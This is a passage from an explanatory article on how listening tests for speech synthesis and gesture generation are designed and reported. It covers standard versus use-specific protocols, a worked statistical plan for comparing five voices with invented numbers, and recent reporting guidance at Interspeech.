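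A wide range suits that project because software that predicts quality needs examples from the whole scale. A paper claiming that its system beats the closest rivals needs a reliable ranking more than meaningful scores, so a narrow test suits it better. Researchers who want both can run a narrow test for the ranking and a separate wide one for the scores, as long as they don't mix the two sets of numbers.

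### One standard test or a test for each use

Nagy and colleagues want gesture researchers to share a protocol, and they cite a 2021 review by Wolfert et al. that had already called for a shared methodology. In the 26 papers they surveyed, some researchers asked whether movement was natural, and others asked whether it was smooth, diverse or realistic. Even for BEAT and BEAT2, some collected ratings, some made people choose a winner, some allowed ties and some had people rank several videos at once.

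Nobody can combine the results of these 26 studies, so the best system could remain unknown even if every study is sound. With a shared protocol, each new study adds to the earlier ones.

Many speech researchers think a single general-purpose test would measure the wrong thing. Bailly and colleagues call general-purpose evaluation of the best current systems "untenable". A system that interprets live speech, for example, must start talking before it has the whole sentence. The ITU recommends keeping one-way telephone delays below 400 milliseconds, which leaves time to look ahead only a word or two. Listeners who rate finished clips can't notice that a system would have started too late. For audiobooks, Bailly and colleagues suggest that listeners press a key whenever they hear a problem, which shows where the reading goes wrong.

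Wagner and colleagues note that blind people who use synthetic speech at very high speeds often prefer formant synthesis, an old technology that sounds robotic, because it performs better at those speeds. Listeners often dislike such voices in ordinary tests, so a naturalness ranking could put the voice most useful to these users near the bottom. Wagner and colleagues also doubt that human speech provides a fixed standard, since an actor's perfect reading of a poem would sound absurd as the answer to a telephone enquiry.

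Researchers can also use standard tests out of habit. Bailly and colleagues credit the Blizzard Challenge's consistent format with making comparisons across years possible, but they add that researchers sometimes copy such protocols without connecting them to any hypothesis.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, want researchers to follow standards such as P.808 wherever they exist. They point out that even papers using the same set of audiobook recordings, LibriSpeech test-clean, test on different parts of it, with 1,234 clips for VALL-E, 40 for MaskGCT and 1,127 for F5-TTS. They expect new measures to multiply at first, before the field converges on common practice.

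The two sides disagree more about the test itself than about procedure. For systems that combine speech with a face or body, Bailly and colleagues propose a standard process for choosing tests instead of a fixed set of tests. Le Maguer and colleagues reject a single set-up for all speech synthesis but want every report to include a justified protocol, a shareable recipe and a critical analysis. Nagy and colleagues offer the BEAT2 protocol as a template that others can adapt to new datasets.

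Much of the difference comes from each field's history. Speech researchers have had a shared test since 2005 and have seen its limits. Gesture researchers still have few direct comparisons, so they would learn a lot from a common test, even one that covered only one use. That test will eventually need replacing too, since Seamless has already matched motion capture on both BEAT2 measures.

### A worked plan for five voices

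Suppose a team has built a TTS system, New, and wants to compare it with two strong rivals, an old system, and human speech. All numbers in this example are invented.

Before collecting any ratings, the team writes down its claim that New reads English audiobooks more naturally than Rival 1 and Rival 2. Since the claim is about which system people should use, the team tests the rivals' released versions and records the exact versions. Every system imitates the speaker in the human recordings, and the team sets every clip to the same loudness.

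The team chooses 100 audiobook sentences that none of the systems saw in training. It recruits 100 listeners, each of whom rates 25 clips, five from each voice, without hearing any sentence twice. Each voice therefore gets 500 ratings. If the gap between two systems varies by 0.5 from listener to listener and from sentence to sentence, and the remaining noise in each rating is 1, the standard error of a gap is

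$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{100} + \frac{0.5^2}{100} + \frac{2 \times 1^2}{500}} \approx 0.095.$$

The test will detect a true gap of 0.27 about 80% of the time and will often miss smaller ones. The team also decides that a gap below 0.2 would not matter to audiobook listeners.

Five voices form ten pairs, but the claim concerns only the two that compare New with each rival. The team therefore divides the 5% threshold by two instead of ten, which gives 97.5% intervals of about ±0.21. It treats any other comparison as exploratory.

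It also sets its rules for excluding listeners in advance. The team checks attention with a recorded instruction to press a particular number, which doesn't depend on a listener's preferences. Excluding people who fail to prefer the human voice would favor the human recordings, and adding a badly damaged clip as a check would widen the range of quality.

The second test should change whatever is most likely to overturn the claim. Testing new listeners would show whether the result depends on the first group, and removing the old system would show whether it depends on that baseline. Asking a different question, such as which voice people would choose for a whole book, would test a different claim, so a different ranking there would not make the first result wrong.

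Side-by-side comparisons can also help by revealing differences that MOS ratings miss. When Minixhofer et al. tested E2-TTS on four kinds of speech, its MOS was closest to that of real speech on children's voices, where it was 0.14 points lower. Yet in side-by-side comparisons, E2-TTS scored worst on children's voices.

The team recruits 100 new listeners from another country, uses 100 new sentences and leaves out the old system. Each listener rates 24 clips. If the ranking stays the same, it has held under all three changes together, but if it differs, the team won't know which change was responsible.

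| Voice | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.20 | 4.10 |
| New | 3.90 | 3.55 |
| Rival 1 | 3.85 | 3.60 |
| Rival 2 | 3.60 | 3.10 |
| Old system | 2.70 | – |

New beats Rival 2 by 0.30 in the first test, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.51, and by 0.45 in the second, so that part of the claim holds. Every score is lower in the second test, but this is no cause for concern because that test has different listeners and no longer includes a weak system.

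New and Rival 1 swap places, but neither lead is close to significant, so the team should not report a reversal. It also should not conclude from the first test that the two are equal. The gap was 0.05, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.26, so New could be better by more than the 0.2 the team had decided would matter.

To claim that two systems are equal for practical purposes, researchers have to show that any gap is probably smaller than a margin they chose beforehand. A common method is to check whether the whole 90% interval for the gap lies inside that margin. With a margin of 0.2 points, the first test just misses, because its interval runs from −0.11 to 0.21. If the team had planned to combine the two tests, the average gap would be 0.00 and the interval would run from −0.11 to 0.11. The team could then report New and Rival 1 as joint first among the synthesisers, equal to within 0.2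 points for reading audiobook sentences to these listeners. Its table should put both names in bold or neither.

*Hearing's Blind Spots* (2026) describes a planned study of where TTS systems can save computation without listeners noticing. Its pilot protocol would have called a version that uses less computation indistinguishable if listeners' success in telling it apart was not significantly above chance and the upper end of the interval was at most 60%. The paper now calls that rule insufficient, partly because the rule treats every answer as independent even when the same person gave several. It recommends first setting a practical margin, then using a model or resampling method that accounts for repeated listeners and sentences.

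### Has practice changed since 2023?

Interspeech, which supplied the papers for two of the surveys of listening tests, now includes some of this advice in its author templates. The 2025 template has a checklist for scientific reporting. In the 2026 template, Interspeech asks authors to state their claims and limitations, explain their measures and give significance tests or confidence intervals.

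The 2026 checklist has no item on listening tests. The nearest item covers newly collected data and asks for the instructions given to annotators and the quality-control methods, which authors could reasonably apply to listeners' ratings. Missing an item is not necessarily grounds for rejection. Cooper and colleagues provide a one-page checklist for reviewing listening tests, but leave its use to reviewers' discretion.

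It is harder to tell whether reporting has improved. Le Maguer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the under-reporting found in 2015 was still predominant almost ten years later, but they relied on a 2023 survey. Nobody seems to have repeated the count on newer speech papers. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Yang and colleagues said that authors often omit how they recruited, screened and paid listeners and what the rating screen looked like, but gave no figures.

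The evidence from gesture research is more direct and less encouraging, since Nagy and colleagues found that none of the papers they surveyed used mismatching.

Researchers are paying more attention to evaluation. *Computer Speech & Language Special Issue "Evaluation of speech and speech synthesis"* (Le Maguer, 2025) invited papers, with a deadline of June 2026. Some recent studies also report their tests in detail. Girard and colleagues describe who could take part in their customer-service test, including the 99% approval rate they required, and give the number of judgements left after exclusions. They played every pair in both orders to different people, so that a preference for the first or second voice could not favour one system. They also state that they recommended headphones but did not require them, so readers know that the listeners' equipment may have varied.
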